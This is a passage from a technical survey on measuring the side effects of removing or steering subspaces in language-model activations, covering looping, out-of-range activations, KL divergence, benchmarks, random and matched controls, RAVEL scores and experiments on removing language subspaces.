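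Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions from the previous section add about 5 to the logit of "the" in Pythia-12B, even in contexts where the model predicts "States". This is roughly as much as they add in contexts where a common word is correct. Because the increase hardly varies, deleting parts of the other dimensions leaves less to outweigh it, which favours common words. Deleting the outlier dimensions themselves makes common words less likely.

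Another component that an edit could delete is a neuron that Stolfo and colleagues found in Pythia-410M. It lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to actual word frequencies, because the model would otherwise predict common words too often.

Liu and colleagues also changed λ directly while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 1,536 school mathematics problems. Multiplying λ by 0.65 removed 14.3% of the model's errors, while raising λ reduced accuracy. Changes of equal size along a random direction only reduced accuracy. In one problem about sharing cookies, the intact model gave 16% probability to "invited", which would have led it to count the host of the party. It produced a comma instead and left the host out. At the lower λ, "invited" ranked first and the answer was correct. This is evidence that the frequency component can determine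 which token ranks first when a common token and one that fits the context have similar probabilities. The experiment did not measure loops, and the improvement was statistically significant in only two of nine models.

### Activations outside the usual range

Most edits act before the last layer, so later blocks process the edited activations. Those blocks were trained on the activations that training text produces. An edit can create an activation that no text would produce, so later blocks may not handle it sensibly.

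*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an edit can produce activations unlike those the model produces naturally. Suppose a model's activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The activations (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which has length 1.41r and lies outside it. The same problem arises for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. The paper also tests three common edits on real models: shifting activations by an average difference, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a subspace between two inputs. In each case, the edited activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples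 differ from each other.

Activations outside their usual range can be harmless. If the next weight matrix multiplies the deviation by zero, the block's output doesn't change. But a deviation can also activate a pathway that stays inactive on normal text. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this only with small constructed examples, so their results establish that unusual activations are common but don't show that they cause incoherence.

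In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28, the average activations for the seven answers lie around a loop. The researchers replaced the model's activation with points on a path from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. When the path followed the loop, probability moved smoothly through Wednesday and Thursday. A straight path cuts across the middle of the loop, where natural activations do not occur. On that path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some cases the combined probability of all words other than the seven days exceeded that of any single day.

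This is the best evidence here on why an edited model might drift off topic. Projecting out a direction in the plane of the loop would also move some activations inside the loop. However, Wurgaft and colleagues did not test removal, and they looked at the answer to a single question rather than long passages of text.

Hiraoka and Inui tested looping more directly. They took texts without repetition and, from the 51st token on, added 1.0 to the activations of randomly chosen MLP neurons as the model generated text. The more neurons they changed, the more texts began to repeat, although the neurons had no known connection with repetition. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that unstable internal states contribute to looping. If so, an edit can cause repetition without deleting anything related to it.

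### Why failure can be sudden

An edit that grows steadily stronger can have little effect for a long time and then ruin the text. One reason is that a model's output can stay almost constant across large regions of activation space and change sharply at their boundaries. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found such regions by moving gradually from one activation to another. They took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". If A and B are the activations at the last token after the first layer, they ran the first prompt with that activation replaced by

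A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. With dissimilar prompts like these, the model's final vector barely moved at first, then changed quickly over a short range of α, and then barely moved again. With similar prompts, such as two that ended in "mist" and "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that both activations were in the same region.

On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the change was sharper in larger models and in models with more training, and almost perfectly gradual in untrained models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

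An ablation that stays within one of these regions would leave the text looking intact, while a slightly larger one could cross a boundary and change the text completely. The analogy is only partial because the researchers moved between two natural activations, whereas an ablation may push activations outside the natural range. The researchers also edited only one token position, while an ablation usually edits all of them.

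Choosing a token also turns gradual changes in the logits into sudden changes in the text. In the three-token example, the logits change steadily with s, but greedy decoding produces the same text until s passes 1.5. By s = 2, the text repeats in a loop.

### Feedback in free generation

A model can show normal surprise on a fixed text and still generate poor text when it continues from its own tokens, as the clipped Llama models showed. For example, if an edit moves 2% of the probability at each step from suitable tokens to bad ones, taking the same proportion from each suitable token, the surprise of a fixed text rises by only about 0.02 per token. But a sample of 64 tokens has a 73% chance of containing at least one bad token, and after that the model is continuing a text unlike the fixed one.

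How far the damage spreads also depends on the layer of the edit. An edit after the last layer can affect later text only through the tokens the model picks, because no attention block follows it. An edit in an earlier layer also spreads through attention.

Disordered text can make further disordered text more likely. λ stayed high in the measurements on shuffled passages, where the context was disordered. When an edited model writes disordered text, that text becomes its context, so common words should gain even more probability. The output of one clipped Llama model is consistent with this. It produced fragments such as "The sum of a" before a long run of "The", though a single sample cannot establish the cause.

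Repeated phrases also reinforce themselves because models learn to continue patterns. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This helps models reproduce names and quotations, but it also makes them more likely to continue a loop. Mahaut and Franzon found that over ten cycles of repetition, Pythia gave the next token in the cycle a rising probability and the entropy of its predictions fell. If each token in a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.9, the model has a 35% chance of completing the phrase once more. At 0.99, the chance is 90%. Random sampling can therefore break a loop early on, but it rarely does so later.

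However, the copying heads may not start the loop. Mahaut and Franzon compared spontaneous loops with loops they induced by putting a phrase in the prompt twice. Two attention heads in Pythia-1.4B favoured the repeated tokens in both cases. In the spontaneous loops, these heads reached their full effect only after the phrase had occurred twice, and many other heads each contributed a little. So an edit might cause only the first repetition, after which undamaged parts of the model sustain the loop. The study excluded cycles of a single token, so its results don't cover runs of "The".

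Individual neurons also contribute to repetition. Hiraoka and Inui compared the average activity of every MLP neuron in the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after repetition began in 1,000 generated texts, and called those with the largest increase repetition neurons. The activity of the strongest ones kept rising as the loop continued. Setting repetition neurons to zero from the start of the repetition reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and had little effect on perplexity. Activating them in texts without repetition caused more loops than activating random neurons did. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence about a kitchen sink, then copied sentences from before the intervention. Most loops continued even with these neurons set to zero, so they are only one of several causes.

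Repairing an edited model by removing the features that produce loops could also damage its ability to repeat text when it should. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified sparse features in Qwen3-8B that stay near zero in ordinary answers but rise sharply and remain high during endless repetition, and it reports that they help cause the repetition. The researchers had expected harmless repetition to involve different features, but the same ones were active when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice test. Because of this risk to useful repetition, they decided against suppressing the features during training.

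## What counts as a side effect and how to measure it

The clipped Llama models had normal perplexity on their source texts but wrote broken English. Whether we call such a model damaged depends on what we measure and on which texts we test, because "unrelated to the target" can mean several things.

### Three strengths of "unrelated"

A text can differ from the target in wording, subject, or the skill it requires. Suppose a researcher uses a French recipe for onion soup to find a subspace, then projects that subspace out of the model's activations. Afterwards, the model does badly on another such recipe and on a French football report, but it adds two-digit numbers as well as before.

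If unrelated text only needs different wording, all three tests count, and the edit has two side effects, one on the second recipe and one on the football report. If the subject must also differ, the second recipe no longer counts, and the only side effect is on the football report. If the text must require a different skill, only the sums count, and the edit has no side effects.

Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on the purpose of the edit. If a model writes worse French about football after an edit, that is the intended result if the goal was to remove French, but a side effect if the goal was to remove recipes. Researchers should therefore name the target and the comparison texts before the test. Otherwise they can pick whichever standard makes the edit look selective.

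### Surprise and KL divergence

The cheapest measurement is to have the edited and unedited models score the same fixed text:

rise in surprise = (edited surprise − unedited surprise) / number of tokens

A rise of 0.1 nats per token in cross-entropy loss means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the edited model gives the text's tokens is about 10% lower. Measuring this loss requires no generated text or judge, and the result is the same every time.

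However, as the clipped Llama models showed, it ignores the probabilities of all tokens except the one that comes next. Suppose the unedited model gives "be" a probability of 0.5, "live" 0.4 and "find" 0.1, and the edit swaps the last two. If the text continues with "be", the rise in surprise is zero, although the edited model is now four times as likely to write "find". KL divergence detects this change because it compares the whole distributions:

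KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

Here p(t) is the unedited model's probability for token t, q(t) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the example it is 0.42.

The order of p and q matters. Suppose an edit raises the total probability of unsuitable tokens from 0.01% to 2% without changing the relative probabilities among the suitable tokens or among the unsuitable ones. Then KL(p‖q) is 0.020, but KL(q‖p) is 0.086. KL(q‖p) gives more weight to tokens that the unedited model would hardly ever write, which are the ones that derail free generation.

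On a fixed text, KL divergence in either order doesn't measure what happens after the edited model writes its first bad token. Letting the edited model write and computing KL(q‖p) at each position of its output includes these effects. On average, the sum over positions equals the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts.

Researchers often measure only a small part of these effects. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) screened candidate directions by the KL divergence each one caused on everyday instructions, with a cut-off of 0.1. They computed it only at the last token of each prompt, so it covers just the first token of the answer.

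Some papers on steering also report a "perplexity" for which the edited model generates a text and the unedited model scores it. This version includes free generation, but it can miss loops. Mahaut and Franzon found that once a phrase has appeared several times, a model gives the next repetition a high probability. An endless loop can therefore get a better score than good prose.

### Benchmarks that miss incoherent text

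In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested how well common measures detect a loss of coherence. They added directions for six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, to the residual streams of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini rated the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of instruction following. Finally, they used the unsteered model to measure the perplexity of the steered answers.

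Strong steering made the answers incoherent, and adding a persona's direction did so at lower strengths than subtracting it. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. IFEval scores fell modestly, and only at those strengths.

Perplexity had no clear relation to coherence. In Qwen, perplexity rose about equally in both directions, although coherence fell faster in one. In Llama, it rose markedly when the researchers added a direction, and roughly followed the loss of coherence.

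The problem probably didn't show up on MMLU because a multiple-choice question needs only a one-letter answer, which is too short for errors to build up. Similarly, Dang and Ngo's refusal edits rewrote many answers but barely changed MMLU scores.

Two details may exaggerate the gap between coherence and the benchmarks, though. Izawa and colleagues sampled the answers for the coherence rating at a temperature of 1.0 but used greedy decoding for MMLU and IFEval. Part of the gap could come from this difference, because sampling sometimes picks unlikely tokens and greedy decoding doesn't. Their coherence rating also covers more than grammar, staying on the subject and not looping. It penalises hallucination and confusion, so a model that invents facts in perfect grammar would lose points. They also steered the models rather than removing anything, so the size of the effect may not carry over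 to ablation.

### Which benchmarks to run

The choice of benchmark can also decide the verdict. Siu and colleagues tested five editing methods on 17 datasets, covering matters such as bias, reasoning and flattery. One method projects a direction out of the activations, one replaces its component with an average, and the other three add a direction. The researchers summarised side effects in a quantity they call entanglement:

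entanglement = √(average of (edited score − unedited score)²)

Entanglement is the root-mean-square change in score across all datasets outside the category the intervention targets. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10.

Averaged over methods, entanglement on reasoning tests stayed below 2% in all three models. It was highest for social behaviours (such as flattering the user or needlessly prolonging a conversation) and for moral and political judgements, where it exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5% in the other two. Testing only reasoning would have made the same edits appear nearly free of side effects.

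Squaring also stops random noise from cancelling out. If an unedited model answers half of its questions correctly and we sample its answers to 100 questions twice, the two scores will typically differ by about 7 points. An entanglement of 5% on a small dataset therefore means little until we know how much the unedited model's score varies between runs.

### Judges and compression

A person or another language model can judge whether answers have bad grammar or change the subject, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. But a judge's labels depend on what it is told. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) had six language models classify one another's answers, and gave them a description of what each question was meant to test. When he repeated the procedure on 216 answers, the judges reproduced 96.3% of their labels with the same instructions, but only 86.6% without the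 description. A judge of side effects should therefore see the edited and unedited answers unlabelled and in random order, without being told what the edit was for.

Judges are slow and can be inconsistent, so a mechanical test for loops is useful alongside them. Compression programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. Gzip reduces fifty repetitions of "to be happy.", about 650 characters, to a few dozen bytes, while English prose of the same length shrinks only to a little over half its size. The ratio of compressed to original size therefore drops sharply when a text loops. It also drops when the loop contains small variations, which a test for exact cycles would miss.

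The compression ratio detects repetition but misses other kinds of incoherence. Random words compress poorly, so they look normal by this measure, as does a fluent answer about the wrong subject. A list or table can compress well even when nothing is wrong with it. Short texts also compress less than long ones, so one should cut all outputs to the same length and compare them with the unedited model's outputs for the same prompts.

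### RAVEL's Cause and Isolation scores

None of these measures checks whether an edit to one fact spares closely related facts, which is the hardest test of selectivity. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* dataset (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) to test this. It contains cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For example, a city's attributes are its country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

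The test swaps part of an activation instead of deleting it. To check a subspace that supposedly holds a city's continent, the researchers run Llama2-7B on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the residual stream at the city's last token. Then they run "Paris is in the continent of" and replace Paris's part of the subspace with Tokyo's:

h(Paris) − P h(Paris) + P h(Tokyo)

If swapping the subspace makes the model answer "Asia", the subspace controls the continent. If the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same swap, the swap has not affected the language.

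*Cause* is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the new value. *Isolation* is the share of prompts about the other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the subspace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions for which the swap most reliably produces the new answer. A multi-task version, MDAS, also learns to keep the other attributes fixed. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, first for entities and then for prompt wordings, both absent from training.

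| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Swapping the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |

These Disentangle scores overstate how well the methods work. An edit that does nothing has a Cause score of about 0 and an Isolation score of about 1, because the tests mostly use facts that the model gets right. Its Disentangle score would therefore be about 50, higher than the scores for sparse autoencoders or principal components. A Disentangle score is hard to interpret without the Cause and Isolation scores it combines.

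Cause and Isolation also trade off against each other. When Huang and colleagues increased the dimensions a method could use from about 1% of the space to about half, Cause generally rose and Isolation fell. A larger subspace contains more of the target but also more of everything else, which is consistent with the earlier overlap calculations.

Intervening on the subspace that DAS learned for a city's continent also changed the city's predicted timezone 62% of the time. MDAS avoided most such effects and could separate language from continent, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude.

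Country and language are hard to separate in the model, as we might expect. Arguably they should change together, since if Paris were in Japan, its people might well speak Japanese. It is more surprising that latitude and longitude are also hard to separate, because Huang and colleagues included them as the least correlated of the pairs they discuss, though both have numbers as answers. Attributes that are nearly unrelated in the world can therefore be hard to separate inside the model, so a researcher's judgment about which attributes are unrelated is a poor substitute for a test.

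### RAVEL in two later benchmarks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark of interpretability methods, includes RAVEL and uses the country, continent and language of cities as attributes. Half of the prompts test the attribute that the swap should change and half test another attribute, so a method that changes nothing again scores at least 50%.

Each method's score comes from its best layer. Across three attributes and two models (Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B), DAS scored between 64% and 85%. Selecting coordinates of the residual stream gave 58% to 80%. Selecting sparse autoencoder features the same way gave 56% to 72%, so the features were no better than the raw coordinates. Country was the hardest attribute for DAS in both models, at 67% and 64%.

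*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used RAVEL to compare more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, separated attributes best, although they were slightly worse at reconstructing activations, the usual measure of quality. Adding features made most designs worse at separating concepts, but generally made Matryoshka autoencoders better at it. A supervised combination of MDAS and coordinate selection reached a Disentangle score of 0.87. This score is not comparable with those in *MIB*, because *SAEBench* used different prompts and kept only the entities and prompt templates that the model handled best.

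Karvonen and colleagues also point out that swapping is an easier test than removal. Changing a few features may be enough to change an answer, even if the model stores the same information in many others. Removing the information requires finding every feature that stores it.

They therefore added a test based on deletion, Targeted Probe Perturbation. For each class of text, they train a probe, a simple classifier that recognises the class from the model's activations. Then they zero the features most relevant to one class and measure the accuracy of every probe. A selective deletion lowers the accuracy of only that class's probe. The test runs on stored activations, so it takes little compute, but it does not measure whether the model's output changes. Its results also depend on whether the probes are retrained after the deletion, which the next section discusses.

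Another of their tests removes dangerous biology knowledge and uses other MMLU subjects to check that the model kept the rest of its knowledge. Given the results of the persona experiment, a good MMLU score is weak evidence that the edited model can still write.

### Random and matched controls

Any measure of damage is hard to interpret without knowing how much damage a comparable but arbitrary edit would do. The simplest comparison is to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. If removing ten French directions raises the model's loss on English text by 0.05, and removing ten random directions raises it by 0.04, then removing the French directions does only slightly more damage than removing arbitrary ones.

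Random controls can expose methods that do not work. The second part of *MIB* compares ways of finding the parts of a model that matter for a task. Mueller and colleagues replace the activations outside the selected parts and measure how far the behaviour departs from the full model's, where 0 is perfect. On a task about choosing the right name in a sentence, random selections in Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.74. The best methods scored 0.01, but information flow routes scored 0.83, which was the worst of the methods tested and also worse than random selection.

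But random subspaces are a weak control for directions with large components. Let C be the average of hhᵀ over the text we score. Projecting out a subspace with projection matrix P deletes, on average, a squared length of

trace(PC)

For a random k-dimensional subspace, the expected value is (k/d) trace(C). In Dang and Ngo's experiment, removing the refusal direction deleted at least 19% of the squared length of ordinary activations in Gemma-2-9B, over 600 times as much as removing a random direction would. If removing the refusal direction does more damage than removing a random one, the reason may simply be that it deletes more of the activation.

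A matched control removes this difference. The researcher looks for other subspaces of the same dimension that delete the same amount. Suppose the direction under study deletes 5% of the squared length. Take two perpendicular principal directions of C, v₁ with a share of 20% and v₂ with a share of 1%, and mix them:

u = cos φ · v₁ + sin φ · v₂

Removing this direction deletes 20 cos²φ + sin²φ percent, which is 5% when φ is about 63°. Other pairs of principal directions give other directions that match this 5%, so one can sample many and report how much their effects vary.

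Plain removal deletes a component's average as well as the variation around it, so the control should match the component's squared length. Matching only the variance would ignore the average, which can be the larger part of what the edit deletes. Replacing a component with its average deletes only the variation, so the control for that edit should match the variance.

Removing a matched control direction can also do a lot of damage, because the direction may contain part of the common mean or of an outlier dimension. The control is still valid, since it shows how much damage comes from deleting that much of the activation, whatever the direction represents.

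Researchers can also compare their subspace with the directions of highest variance, which they can find without labels. If removing the top ten principal directions erases French just as well and does no more damage to other text, the labelled French examples added nothing. *SAEBench* includes such a baseline, which treats principal components fitted to 200 million activations as if they were learned features.

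### Changed wording and changed behaviour

Random controls also help in free generation, where almost any edit changes the text. Jalal-Kamali studied how Llama-3.3-70B responds to mildly objectionable requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. On 42 of 100 such requests, the model asked the user to clarify instead of answering. To find a direction, he subtracted the average activation on the other requests from the average on these. He then projected that direction out at all 80 layers. He did this twice, each time finding the direction from one half of the requests and testing it on the other half.

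| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions, unedited | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Clarifying questions, direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Clarifying questions, random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Texts changed, direction removed | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Texts changed, random direction removed | 42 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, removing a random direction changed the wording of almost every answer but hardly affected how often the model asked for clarification, so changed wording is not evidence of changed behaviour. Counting only how many texts changed would have made the experiment's two edits look much alike.

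Removing a random direction changes many answers, even though in a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions that direction holds only about 0.012% of an activation's squared length on average. A long answer eventually reaches a point where two tokens are almost equally probable. With greedy decoding, a tiny shift is enough to reverse their order, and the model then predicts every later token from a different text.

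A count of changed answers should therefore be reported alongside the count for a random edit of the same kind, which shows how often the wording changes regardless of what the edit targets. In Jalal-Kamali's work, random edits changed 84% to 88% of answers. Dang and Ngo use a stricter threshold for counting an answer as rewritten, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Jalal-Kamali did not match the random direction for the amount it deleted, so the drop in clarifying questions could in principle come from removing any large direction. His steering results make this less likely, because the share of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0% to 86% as he went from subtracting the direction under study to adding it. He also didn't test the removal on other kinds of request, so the experiment measures the effect on the target behavior but not side effects.

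### When a subspace works for the wrong reason

Even a subspace that outperforms its controls may not be the one the model normally uses. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe how swapping activations along a learned direction can change the output through a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but no later part of the model reads it. The second is read by later layers, but it is 0 for both prompts. Neither coordinate does anything to distinguish the prompts in the output. Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which points halfway between the two axes. Prompt A's component along v is 0.71 and B's is −0.71. Replacing B's component with A's adds (1, 1) to B's activation:

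(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The swap carried the difference between the prompts from a coordinate that later layers don't use into one that they do.

Makelov and colleagues studied swaps, but the same arithmetic applies to removal. Projecting out v turns A into (0.5, −0.5) and B into (−0.5, 0.5), so the second coordinate, which was 0 for both prompts, is now nonzero.

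They found real cases in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John hand something to someone, the model predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Using DAS, they learned a direction among the neurons of one MLP block that seemed to record the order of the two names. Swapping activations along this direction between prompts reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Then they deleted the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero. That part cannot affect the output, so deleting it should have made no difference if the direction was genuine, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping all of the block's neurons at once strengthened the preference by 8%.

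A direction learned in the residual stream at the output of the same layer passed both checks. Its effect was 140.7% (above 100% means that the model usually came to prefer the wrong name). The effect was 127.5% when the researchers kept only the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads read, and 123.6% when they swapped the whole vector.

The illusion also appeared when they edited facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In GPT-2 Small, they found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers, so success on the target doesn't prove that the block does anything relevant.

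They recommend learning subspaces in the residual stream, since all information from earlier layers has to pass through it, and checking more than the final output. RAVEL's tests follow the first recommendation, so their DAS results are less exposed to this illusion. Removing an illusory direction can disturb a pathway that other text relies on, even if the direction passes every test on its target, so only tests on other text can detect this side effect.

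### A table of every subspace against every text

The most direct way to measure side effects is to test every subspace on every kind of text. Researchers can find a subspace from each of several kinds of text, then remove one subspace at a time and record how much surprisal rises on new examples of every kind. New examples matter most for the kind of text the subspace came from, because a score on the original text would partly reflect details specific to that text.

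The numbers below are invented. They show the rise in surprise per token after projecting out subspaces of equal dimension.

| Subspace removed | French letters | Physics lessons in English | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| From French letters | 1.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| From physics lessons | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| From Python code | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Random, deletes as much as the physics subspace | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

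Removing the French subspace does fifteen times as much damage to French letters as to physics lessons. The removal is selective, but it still has side effects, since the damage to physics lessons is 0.08, well above the 0.01 from removing a random subspace. Part of that 0.08 may arise because removing the French subspace deletes more of the activation than removing a random one does. A matched control for French would show how much.

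Removing the physics subspace harms French and Python almost as much as physics, but removing the matched control causes most of the same damage. Subtracting the control's damage leaves 0.30 for physics, 0.10 for French and 0.07 for Python. So the subspace contains something specific to physics, along with a large component that the model needs for all text, possibly the common mean. Subtracting the mean from the activations before looking for the subspace might prevent much of the damage to unrelated text. The ordinary random control alone would not have explained why removing the subspace harms all three kinds of text.

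If a column shows damage under every edit, including the random ones, that kind of text is probably just fragile. In the 67-behaviour steering experiment, the affected behaviour explained more of the variation in side effects than the steered one did.

The table's columns determine what counts as "unrelated" text. Here they cover differences in subject and skill. To test differences in wording, one could find a subspace from each of two separate sets of French letters and check whether removing either subspace harms the model equally on both sets.

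Selective clipping shows the opposite pattern, with little damage to the source text and a lot to the others. tailcalled's four texts would have needed a table of 16 cells, one for each pairing of subspace and text, and a random row of four. tailcalled chose the number of dimensions to keep damage to each subspace's own source text close to zero, so only the other 12 cells and the random row would have been informative.

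Each cell should report both the average and the worst result over many texts, since Zhu and colleagues found that compression can spare most passages but badly damage a few. The same layout works for free generation, with a column for each kind of prompt and either the share of looping answers or a judge's rating in the cells. This version also needs a row for the unedited model, because it too will loop on some prompts.

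## What happens when a labelled subspace is removed: language, silent reasoning, toxicity and pain

Researchers have weakened or deleted subspaces that they associate with language, unspoken reasoning, toxicity and pain. None of these experiments tested several subspaces on several unrelated kinds of text, as the table at the end of the previous section would require. The pain experiment tried many edits but only on one kind of conversation, while the reasoning experiment covered fourteen tasks with one kind of edit. The side effects each study found depended heavily on what the researchers chose to score.

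### Language that survives its own removal

A model's activations differ when the same maths problem is written in Thai rather than English. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues proposed that the part of this difference that marks the language hinders reasoning. They weakened this part in the middle layers of multilingual models and strengthened it near the output, where the model needs it to answer in the right language. They reported better maths scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) later examined what such an edit removes and what else it changes.

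They took 7,500 competition problems in English, with machine translations into ten other languages, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. One of their methods, MEAN-SVD, averages the activations for each language and finds the directions in which the eleven averages differ. There are at most ten such directions, just as two points differ along one line and three within one plane. Their other method, DIFFPCA, subtracts the average activation over a problem's eleven versions from the activation for each version. It then rescales the differences from all problems to length 1 and finds their principal directions, of which there can be more than ten.

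Both subspaces contain far more of the difference between translations than expected by chance. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, ten DIFFPCA directions contained on average 47.9% of the squared length of the difference between two versions of an unseen problem, and 100 directions contained 74.0%. A random 100-dimensional subspace contained 2.8%, which matches the chance value of 100/3,584.

The researchers then projected out each subspace completely and used linear probes to check whether the activations still revealed which of the eleven languages they came from. A *frozen* probe is trained on unedited activations and then classifies edited ones, while a *retrained* probe is trained on edited activations too.

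A frozen probe and a retrained probe can give opposite results. Suppose French activations lie near (10, 1) and English ones near (4, −1). A probe could learn to label activations French whenever the first coordinate is above 7. After we project out the first axis, the activations lie near (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the frozen probe labels them all English. A retrained probe can use the second coordinate to label them all correctly.

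This is roughly what happened in three of the four models. Punglia and colleagues ran the probes on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems that professionals had translated into the same eleven languages. The table gives the accuracy of frozen probes after ten dimensions were removed at a single layer. Without the removal, accuracy was 100%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored about 9%.

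| Model | MEAN-SVD | DIFFPCA | Highest-variance directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

Retrained probes scored above 99.7% in every test, including those that removed 100 dimensions. The language was therefore still easy to read from what remained, and the low scores in the table only mean that the old classifiers had stopped working. Removing the highest-variance directions, which the researchers found without labels, damaged those classifiers about as much as removing the language subspaces. If the only control had been random, the damage would have looked specific to language.

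So much information probably survived because the languages still had different averages on the grade-school problems used for the probes, in directions outside the removed subspace. With ten directions, the MEAN-SVD subspace contains every difference between the eleven averages on the competition problems, so removing it makes those averages equal. But on the grade-school problems, the same kind of subspace contained only 24.0% to 44.8% of the squared length of the translation differences, measured in each model at the middle layer where it contained least. A classifier can combine many tiny differences across the thousands of dimensions that remain.

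Punglia and colleagues edited stored activations one layer at a time and did not run the model from the edited activations. The probe results therefore don't show whether the model would have used the surviving information when generating text.

### Correct answers in the wrong language

For the generation experiment, the researchers used a much milder edit on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it only while the model processed the prompt. The standard version subtracted 30% of the component in the language subspace at each of ten middle layers and added 30% at each of the last eight. They tried 37 versions, varying the subspace, the number of dimensions, the strength and the formula.

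They scored each answer on whether the number was right, whether the text was in the problem's language, and whether both were true, which they call joint accuracy. The table shows the unedited model, the edited version with the highest accuracy and the edited version with the highest joint accuracy. Both edited versions use MEAN-SVD subspaces.

| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
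| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten dimensions, half the standard edit energy | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One dimension, standard strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Across 2,750 answers, the ten-dimensional edit produced about 81 more correct numbers but about 242 fewer correct answers in the language of the problem. Judged by maths accuracy alone, it would have been the best of the 37 edits.

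To test whether a change of language could explain gains of this size, Punglia and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the activations. They replaced its eight worked examples and answer cue with Chinese versions and left the question in its original language. Averaged over nine languages other than English and Chinese, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 3.42 points, the share of answers in the right language fell by 95.45 points, and joint accuracy fell by 58.22 points. With English examples, accuracy rose by 1.78 points and joint accuracy fell by 40.49 points.

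The resemblance suggests that the activation edit raised accuracy by moving the model towards a language in which it does maths better. It doesn't prove this, because a prompt and an edit can raise the same score in different ways. Another possible cause is the 512-token limit on answers in the edited runs, since 78.8% of the unedited model's Telugu answers reached that length. If an edited model switches to a language that needs fewer tokens, it can finish more answers without reasoning any better.

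The change of language can at least be avoided when the prompt causes it. In GLM-Z1, English examples lowered joint accuracy from 70.44% to 14.71%, and adding an instruction to answer in the language of the problem raised it to 72.49%. Accuracy recovered similarly in a second run, though to slightly below the original level.

The one-dimensional edit looks better, raising joint accuracy by 1.60 points (44 more answers out of 2,750) with almost no change of language. But the researchers chose it as the best of 37 versions using the same problems they scored it on, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Only three of the 37 beat the unedited model on joint accuracy. Punglia and colleagues say the gain needs confirmation on other problems. None of the versions used a random subspace, so we also don't know how much an arbitrary edit of the same size would have changed joint accuracy.

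### Deleting words that the model has not said

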